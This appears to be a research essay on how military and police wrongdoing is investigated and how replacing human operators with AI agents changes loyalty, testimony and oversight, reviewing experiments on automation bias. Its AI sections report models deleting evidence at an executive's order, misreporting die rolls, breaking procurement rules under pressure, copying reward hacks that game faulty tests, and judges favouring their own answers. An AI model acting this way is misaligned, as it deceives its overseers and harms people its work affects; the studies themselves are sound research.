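The people who decide whether to investigate a military unit often command it. Arango (2023) explains in *Flawed From the Start* that a Marine Corps commander has almost sole authority over whether to open a command investigation. The commander also appoints the investigator, generally someone lower in the same chain of command whose usual job may be flying aircraft or managing supplies. An investigator who criticises the command may damage its reputation and his own career.

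A command can avoid learning about wrongdoing by delaying an investigation. In November 2005, American marines killed 24 civilians in Haditha, Iraq. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, the Marine Corps did not investigate until three months later, although its rules required prompt reporting.

*In Search of Answers*, a 2020 report by the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, reviews 228 American military investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. The research team gave its main results in the Just Security article *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*. Military investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%. Many relied entirely on military records and military witnesses.

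These omissions can change the result. In March 2017 an American strike on two snipers in Mosul brought down a building and killed more than 100 civilians. Neither the Americans nor their Iraqi allies had known that people were sheltering inside, and the military learned the facts by sending 12 investigators. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) also cites an unpublished Defense Department study of Afghanistan, which found that in 90% of the cases analysed, the first assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later found.

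An investigation may be incomplete for reasons other than a cover-up, such as a bombed village being too dangerous to visit. Some investigators asked local people for photographs or interviewed witnesses elsewhere. But the research team found that investigators who had not taken such steps rarely explained why. Because commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway, investigators had little to lose by doing less.

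A finding that nobody committed an offence is sometimes correct. Task & Purpose's *The military keeps finding it did nothing wrong when it investigates itself* reports that after a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's inspector general called the strike "an honest mistake" and left any discipline to the chain of command. That conclusion is consistent with Heller's account of the law, under which an honest misidentification is not a war crime. Outsiders can judge such a finding only if they can see the evidence behind it.

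### The Port Shuaiba inquiry

In December 2026 outsiders saw some of the evidence in a case that did not involve AI. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. The Army's nearly 400-page report includes sworn statements from survivors. It concludes that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Associated Press, which obtained the report, found that many of the statements conflicted with this conclusion.

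| | The official account | Soldiers' sworn statements |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence | All American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones | Soldiers had tried to get a counter-drone system, and one reported that the Army called it "not a priority" for the port |
| Shelter | A general told investigators that the port had high barriers, enough bunkers and upgraded bunker doors | One soldier said his bunker had no doors; another said the Army had refused overhead cover for the tin-roofed command post |
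| Medical care | The wounded reached a hospital swiftly | Soldiers drove the wounded to hospital in civilian vehicles while ambulances stood nearby |

US Army Central, the headquarters for Army units in the Middle East, began the inquiry into a deployment it had helped to order. The two generals responsible for the soldiers at the port had been following orders from US Army Central and from Central Command above it.

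An American official told the Associated Press that the investigators set out to establish the facts of the attack and were not looking for wrongdoing, which would have required a different approach. The official said they recommended no discipline, but since they were not looking for wrongdoing, this is weak evidence that nobody deserved discipline.

The soldiers' statements are not conclusive either. Survivors of an attack may not know what other bases needed, and the Army told one unit that it was saving the materials for another location. Commanders may have made a reasonable choice with limited equipment. But that would mean the Army protected some places by leaving others with less protection, and "every effort" poorly describes what it did at the port. More than 50 pages of the report are blank, and the reasons for the choice may be in those withheld pages.

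The survivors had lost friends in the attack, and loyalty to the dead gave them a reason to speak. Fear and friendship do not seem to have stopped them from speaking to the investigators. The Army had their accounts and still reached a more favourable conclusion. Its interest in its own reputation is a more plausible explanation for this than a code of silence among soldiers.

### Loyalty that exposes wrongdoing

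One of the wounded, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress in November and asked for an outside investigation. He was still in the Army when he questioned its conduct. Insiders like him often know what happened, and they may care more than an outsider would about what their group has done.

The same ties can lead soldiers to refuse an order. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot villagers while others in their company killed hundreds. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, learned of the massacre because friends in the unit confided in him. The Army opened a full investigation only after he wrote to members of Congress.

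Peer influence can also reduce police misconduct. In the London study, officers' risk of misconduct fell when colleagues with a bad record left the group. Nearly 85% of the officers in Weisburd and colleagues' survey thought a chief who took a strong position against abuse could make a big difference. An officer who cares what colleagues think may behave better if those colleagues disapprove of misconduct.

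People who report wrongdoing may still suffer for it. Frank Serpico's fellow officers in New York ostracised him after he exposed corruption in the force in 1971, according to PBS. Someone must also act on what they report. In 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd that included many women and children near Baghuz in Syria, killing about 70 people by the military's first estimate. Ramming Chappell (2024) recounts that an Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime, which created a legal duty to investigate. The later inquiry led to no disciplinary action.

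## What changes when the agent is an AI with no colleagues or career

Suppose the army replaces the operator on the night shift with an AI agent, software that can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The agent compares drone footage with photographs of wanted militants and sends the matches to the commander. It has no friend on the shift to protect and no pension to lose. If it reports that a match is wrong, nobody can shun it or block its promotion.

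The agent would also be easier to investigate. The army could record every picture it received and every step it took. Investigators could question it for days without showing it the other evidence. They could give it the same two pictures again, or in better light, and see whether it still matched the electrician to the militia leader. They couldn't repeat the test this way with a human operator, because they can't recreate the state he was in ten hours into a bad shift. And if the agent proved unreliable, the army could switch it off without a hearing or a union grievance.

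Some of this is hard to do. The software in the electrician's case retrains itself every week, so the army could repeat the test only if it had kept the old version. Many AI models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so repeating the test would show investigators how often the agent makes such a mistake but perhaps not why it made this one. An AI's account of its own conduct can be false, so investigators would need other records to check it. Although the software has no stake in whether it is withdrawn, its users may resist, as when British police forces objected to a higher face-match threshold.

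An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can refuse an order or report a crime, while a face-matching program cannot. Most of the relevant experiments concern large language models.

### AI henchmen

Fear for their careers and liberty keeps some officers quiet, but it also stops some from breaking the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues develop this point in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which covers future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent is loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. A law-following AI would be loyal but would refuse to do anything illegal, while an "AI henchman" would break the law whenever that served its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman's caution to that of a drug smuggler who obeys the speed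 limit because a traffic stop would endanger the business.

A human official who carries out an unlawful order risks prosecution or a lawsuit, which gives them a reason to refuse. An AI agent loyal only to its principal would refuse only if the order might get the principal into trouble. It would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. Prosecutors usually start with a frightened subordinate and work upwards, and they could not do this if the subordinate were such an agent.

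O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about losing people who refuse for reasons of conscience. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and a few did so at My Lai. If software that obeyed the head of state did their work, he or she would need fewer people to cooperate.

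In one of the article's examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and he loses much of his eyesight. Under American law he can sue her personally, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff would not be liable because the agent deceived them, and in this example the state is immune from lawsuits. In Bovens's terms, the harm is the same but there is no longer an actor who has to answer for it. A legislature could close this particular gap by letting the prisoner sue the state, but someone would have to notice it first.

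The argument does not show that AI agents will behave like henchmen. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that people design these systems and can decline to use the bad ones. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and to keep an agent out of sensitive government work until someone has shown that it follows the law. The armed forces already turn away most convicted felons on similar grounds.

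One obstacle is that developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent will follow any given set of rules. Another is that every refusal has a downside for the customer, so some customers will prefer an agent that will break the law for them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its purpose, which makes it hard to confirm that an agent treats the law as binding.

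### How readily machines obey

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how much cheating people ask for and how much of it their agents carry out. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others left the reporting to a simple program:

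- When people had to state which number the program should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The last figure is low partly because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. Still, people asked for more dishonesty when they did not have to state it explicitly. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Rahwan says that using AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". The commander's target of 150 reviews a shift works rather like the dial, since he never told anyone to approve wrong matches.

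In a later experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions for a die-roll task in ordinary language, and both human agents and language models received them. The human agents earned money for complying, but they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, across this task and a similar one about tax evasion. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

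If an unlawful order had to pass through five people in a chain of command, each with an independent 40% chance of complying, it would get through about 1% of the time (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01). With five machines, each with a 60% to 95% chance of complying, it would get through between 8% and 77% of the time. In real chains, these decisions are not fully independent. Soldiers in the same unit influence one another, and Kolt expects agents built on the same underlying model to share its flaws, so five copies might provide little more protection than one.

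Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating at dice after any warning, even a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. The three other models mostly continued unless the message explicitly forbade misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. An agency that relied on this method would have to foresee and forbid each kind of dishonesty.

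The stakes in these experiments were a few cents, and the models are now old. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 mostly newer models on a far more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to see the chief executive and then messaged from the basement that he was bleeding. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. Twelve of the 16 models did so in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never did, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time.

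OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 had deleted the evidence in all ten runs, which suggests that developers can change how a model responds to such orders. But a refusal in one setting is weak evidence of a refusal in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted the messages, yet in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues it carried out 98% of the orders to cheat at dice. Tests limited to serious crimes would have missed its readiness to misreport numbers. In police work, similar small dishonesty could produce a witness statement slightly stronger than what the witness said.

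Rivasseau's experiment used a single scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Repeating a case can help an investigator estimate how often a model acts a certain way, but it can't establish what the model did on a particular occasion. Given identical instructions, xAI's Grok 4 deleted evidence five times, declined four times and once tried to raise the alarm.

### Fines, bosses and deadlines

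Threats can affect what a language model does, even though nobody can imprison it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was given as a command with no mention of a penalty, ten of the models followed it every time.

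Adding a penalty sometimes reduced compliance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34% when the instructions mentioned a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit was likely. Other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, followed the rule with or without a small fine. The company would have paid the fine, so a model that weighed it against the savings was acting much like the company's henchman. Economists have seen the same effect at a daycare centre, where a fine for late collection led more parents to come late, apparently because they treated it as a price.

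Some models complied much more often after reading that another company had been fined. Under a weakly enforced rule, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went from 8% compliance to 92%. A manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier often reduced compliance to zero. Compliance also fell when an employee said the purchase was urgent, and no model then complied more than 9% of the time under the weakly enforced rule. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user wanted fully restored compliance in only one model.

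Each combination of model and conditions had at most 25 runs, so individual percentages are rough, and buying toner is very different from approving a strike. But police officers and soldiers often work under a superior's orders and time pressure, and an agency can't assume that an AI will follow a rule in its instructions under those conditions.

Kolt considers punishing the agents themselves by switching them off, altering them or banning them from certain activities. He doubts that developers would willingly build in sanctions that could cost them business, and is unsure whether the threat would deter an agent. Switching off a bad system still protects people it might have harmed, even if it doesn't deter other systems.

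### Cheating that spreads without friendship

The studies of police officers in Chicago and London could not separate loyalty from imitation. AI agents allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can give identical agents the same task and change only what they see of one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit honest work that failed, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

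In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

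These agents had no friends to protect and no shared danger, so bad conduct can evidently spread without a code of silence. Vaid thinks agents took the "accepted" label as permission, because the same cheat spread less without it. Agents could also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem in the same session, but a fresh agent working from their notes cheated at nearly the ordinary rate. Operators can therefore limit the spread of cheating by restarting agents, which a police chief cannot do with a squad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater and no "accepted" label,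 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody has shown the same effect among agents that identify suspects or targets. The software in the electrician's case has a comparable weakness, though, because it learns from the matches that hurried operators approve. Vaid's models were not retrained, so it is still unknown whether approving wrong matches would do lasting damage to that software.

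### When an AI reports wrongdoing

Claude Opus 5.5 had an easy way to report the faulty test, because the instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. Reporting a crime by one's own organisation to an outsider is different, and researchers disagree about what to count as whistleblowing. The software developer Simon Willison describes a test called SnitchBench, which counts only attempts to contact government agencies or the media, not emails to the company's own compliance office. Another test, WhistleBench, includes messages to internal compliance and legal teams. If a police AI alerted only the force's professional standards department, WhistleBench would therefore count it as whistleblowing, but SnitchBench would not.

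Developers have reservations about AI agents reporting wrongdoing. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it listed whistleblowing among the behaviours related to misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what people intend (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). An agent that misreads a file and writes to a newspaper could expose an informant or ruin an innocent officer.

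*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that report wrongdoing. An agent would normally go to internal compliance first. If the matter were urgent or the internal report failed, the agent could go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone would check each claim against the evidence, and a report outside the approved channels would count as an unauthorised disclosure. The proposal covers reports about the company that makes the agent, so it would need adapting for a police force, where the wrongdoer may be the user.

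They also point out that an AI agent answers to both its user and its producer. The user can watch what it does and adjust some of its behaviour, but the producer can also inspect and change its internal workings. This changes what retaliation can achieve. Frank Serpico's colleagues could make his life miserable, but they could not make him forget what he had seen or stop wanting to report it. A vendor that disliked an agent's reports could retrain it so that no later copy would make them. Even though the agent would have nothing to fear, its reports might never reach the public.

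Human witnesses may be the better safeguard. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people gave instructions to a human or an AI agent in a die-reporting task where cheating could cost a charity money. Delegating to AI did the charity more harm. But when observers could pay to flag an instruction and cancel the gain, their reports fully offset the extra harm. Observers reacted to how unethical the instruction was, regardless of whether a human or an AI received it. Real whistleblowers may lose their careers, and they can only report instructions they get to see.

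### AI judges that favour their own answers

A force with too many records for people to read might use one AI to review another. The reviewer can still be partial, even though it has no colleagues. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as the tendency of a language model judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

To test whether models prefer their own answers because they are better, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each model ranked its own medical answers with how outside judges ranked them. Every model ranked its own more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so removing the names would not make a model's review of its own answers impartial.

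A model's self-preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found signs of favour in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, but relatively little self-preference in OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats the judge's origin as an experimental variable, and a force could likewise have models from several developers review the same cases.

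These studies concern the quality of answers, on which judges can reasonably differ. Clear rule-breaking may be easier to judge fairly. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. The question of whether an officer had enough evidence besides a face match to justify an arrest probably falls between answer quality and clear rule-breaking.

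### The people around the system

Replacing the operator with an AI agent removes one person's loyalties, but the people around the agent still have their own interests. The commander has a reputation to protect, and an analyst who notices that the agent approves doubtful matches still needs the commander's goodwill for his next posting. A senior officer who argued for buying the system may not want to hear that it fails, and the procurement team that tested it has its own judgement to defend. *Hiding Behind Machines* notes that people delegate partly to avoid blame, and all of these people can try to shift responsibility to the agent.

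The agency and the vendor also depend on each other. The vendor wants its contract renewed and the agency does not want to admit that it bought a bad product, so both may prefer a quiet software update to an inquiry. The vendor can examine the agent's internal workings and the agency generally cannot, so an investigator may need technical help from a company that the findings could embarrass. Slavkovik and colleagues list further reasons producers might resist building agents that report on them, including the cost and the risk that someone could misuse the reporting function to extract secrets. The two organisations can also have personal ties. For example, some former officers work for Palantir, which supplies software for military targeting.

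Buyers may choose the less honest product. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A police force might well prefer the system that produces the most suspects, even if it would never set out to buy a dishonest one.

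| | In human officers and soldiers | When an AI agent does the work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Colleagues protect one another and shun those who report | No friendships, but many models obey a criminal boss, copy a teammate's cheating or favour their own answers | Experiment |
| Fear | Deters people from reporting, and also from breaking the law | The agent has no retaliation or prison to fear; the people around it still do | Argument alone |
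| Career | Pensions and promotion give people reasons to hide mistakes | The agent has none; the vendor's contract and the buyers' careers remain | Argument alone |
| Conscience | Some people refuse unlawful orders | Refusal varies with the model and the request; in Köbis and colleagues' tests, machines refused less often than people | Experiment |
| Testimony | Witnesses may stay silent, or testify against superiors in exchange for leniency | Investigators can question the agent repeatedly but cannot offer it a deal, and its owner may be able to erase its memory | Argument alone |
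| Deterrence of the agent | Discipline and prosecution give subordinates a reason to refuse | A stated fine can raise or lower compliance, depending on the model and the size of the fine | Experiment |
| Deterrence of superiors | A subordinate who fears prosecution may refuse or talk | Superiors lose this check unless the law holds them responsible for what the agent does | Argument alone |

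## Experiments on people who check an AI's recommendations

Most rules on police and military AI rely on a human operator to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do this, usually by giving volunteers a task, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses something because the software did not flag it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian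 aircraft, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether to fire missiles in a simulation, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They then answered again and chose whether to fire. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its advice was in fact random.

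When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67% of the time. After the disagreement, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing at random. Most of the changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, because most first answers had been correct.

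The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. People still deferred 65% of the time to a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, so a plain interface would probably not have protected the electrician.

The participants could not look at the marked image again, and nobody told them whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. Deferring to a second opinion about something they barely remembered was not obviously foolish. The operator on the night shift, unlike the participants, can see both photographs while she decides. Holbrook and colleagues also did not test a human adviser, so their results don't show that a robot sways people more than a colleague would.

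### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Participants in a larger experiment could check the advice themselves, at least in the easier rounds. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

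Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving an algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the best informed is less certain. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants who got every practice question wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

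Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. The number of trials suggests that these rates include cases where the participant had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. If so, participants switched more often than these rates indicate when the algorithm contradicted them. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice.

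This is encouraging, but the two groups differed in more than military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but some members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. An army should not assume from this result that a short course would make its operators as careful as the cadets.

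### Face matching

Experiments on face matching are closest to what a police operator does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that both photographs showed the same person. One group also saw labels saying that a computer had judged each pair to be the "same person" or "different people", a second group saw the same labels credited to a human, and a third saw no labels. Of the volunteers who saw labels, half saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people".

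The labels shifted volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but volunteers remained just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A label credited to a human had as much influence as one credited to a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted humans less at this task.

A second reviewer who knows what the first one decided may therefore add less protection than a police force expects. In the burglary case, the trained operator's approval may sway the investigating officer as much as the software swayed the operator. This is why it matters that the European Union's AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches separately.

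Poor images probably increase people's reliance on the algorithm. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. Police footage is often dark or blurred, which makes the software's output harder for an operator to check and may also make her rely on it more.

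Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested whether a person and a system do better together. They showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's answers, but it would have reached 92.3% if they had accepted all of them.

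Participants lost accuracy both by rejecting some of the system's correct answers and by accepting some of its wrong ones. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's incorrect one in 138 of 774 cases. They did so in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure.

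This may not justify removing the human check from police work, because the participants had only two photographs, which had disappeared by the time they saw the system's answer. An officer can look again and may know other facts, such as that the suspect was in prison on the night of the burglary. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that software can help people notice the rare pairs that do not match, although it can also bias them.

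### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may follow advice mainly when it confirms what she already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

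The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find the pattern. They ran this test shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which they suspect had made officials more alert. The finding therefore applies to members of the public, and it is unclear how far it applies to officials at other times.

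Some evidence comes from American courts, where judges may see a score estimating the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green cites studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An average can hide this kind of disparity. For example, officers who reject half of all wrong face matches might reject most of those that point to white suspects and few of those that point to Black suspects. Auditors would find the difference only if they counted the groups separately.

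### How far the results apply to real work

Nearly all of these participants were volunteers who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task where nobody could get hurt. Professionals know their work better and have more reason to be careful. But they also get tired, and they may use a system for months without seeing it fail. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Holbrook's robot was wrong half the time and Hua's system about 8% of the time, whereas the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts are almost always right. The experiments could therefore overestimate how often an officer would question an alert.

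The limited evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in risk scores. He also cites research finding that police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, found that participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none reported following it blindly. This is somewhat reassuring about moral questions, but it relies on participants' own explanations of their behaviour. Howard's volunteers distrusted human judgement more than a machine's, yet both influenced them equally.

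The experiments described here mostly gave people a label or a brief recommendation. A language model can add a fluent justification, and Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more. If language models' justifications have the same effect, reviewers may find it harder to question a police summary that gives reasons for suspecting someone than a similarity score alone.

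### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. The weakest restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having someone click a button. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other evidence.

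In Green's view, even this last version requires something people cannot reliably do. They can already overrule most high-stakes systems but often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations do not reliably improve their judgement, and people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because they expect it to outperform their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than doing the task.

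Green argues that the rules also do harm by making a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court needed evidence that judges could catch its errors but had very little.

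An agency can also use the human reviewer to promote an algorithm while playing down its influence. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who accepted that opinion, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts.

Green would require the agency to justify the system in writing before using it and to provide evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Under this rule, the night-shift commander would have had to show that operators could catch wrong matches at 150 reviews a shift.

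The experiments support Green's doubts about the reliability of human review, although people catch some errors and the Allegheny staff caught many. His second argument still holds, because an agency can cite human review in its defense even when reviewers catch half the errors. Green adds that better oversight would make an unjust system harder to oppose. He accepts that some improvement is possible and leaves how much as an open research question.

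### Whether better conditions help

The evidence for training comes partly from the West Point cadets, who may have differed from the public in ways other than their training. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. He reads it as showing that training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it.

More time probably helps as well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines decisions made with erroneous scores, cites findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. Hua's participants changed their answers more often when they had two seconds to view the faces than when they had ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors with less time, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the test could easily have missed a difference.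 The labels still swayed Howard's volunteers, who had no time limit.

A reviewer could also record her own judgement before seeing the software's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which techniques that made people think harder reduced over-reliance, and they suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears. But their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, as had Hua's, and many still deferred to it. The first answer may also not be fully independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Recording the first answer would still help an investigator see whether the reviewer changed her mind after the software disagreed.

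Accountability may make people check an AI's recommendations more carefully. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they were socially accountable for their decisions. An operator who expects to be asked about her approvals has a reason to spend longer on each recommendation, if her quota leaves enough time.

None of the experiments above varied the number of cases per shift, so the argument for smaller caseloads rests mainly on arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 matches, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors if she spends five minutes on each match but only 40% if she spends 20 seconds. Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender.

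| Time per match | Matches reviewed | Total reviewing time | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 83 hours | 40 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 20 | 30 |
| 20 seconds | 15,000 | 83 hours | 300 | 450 |

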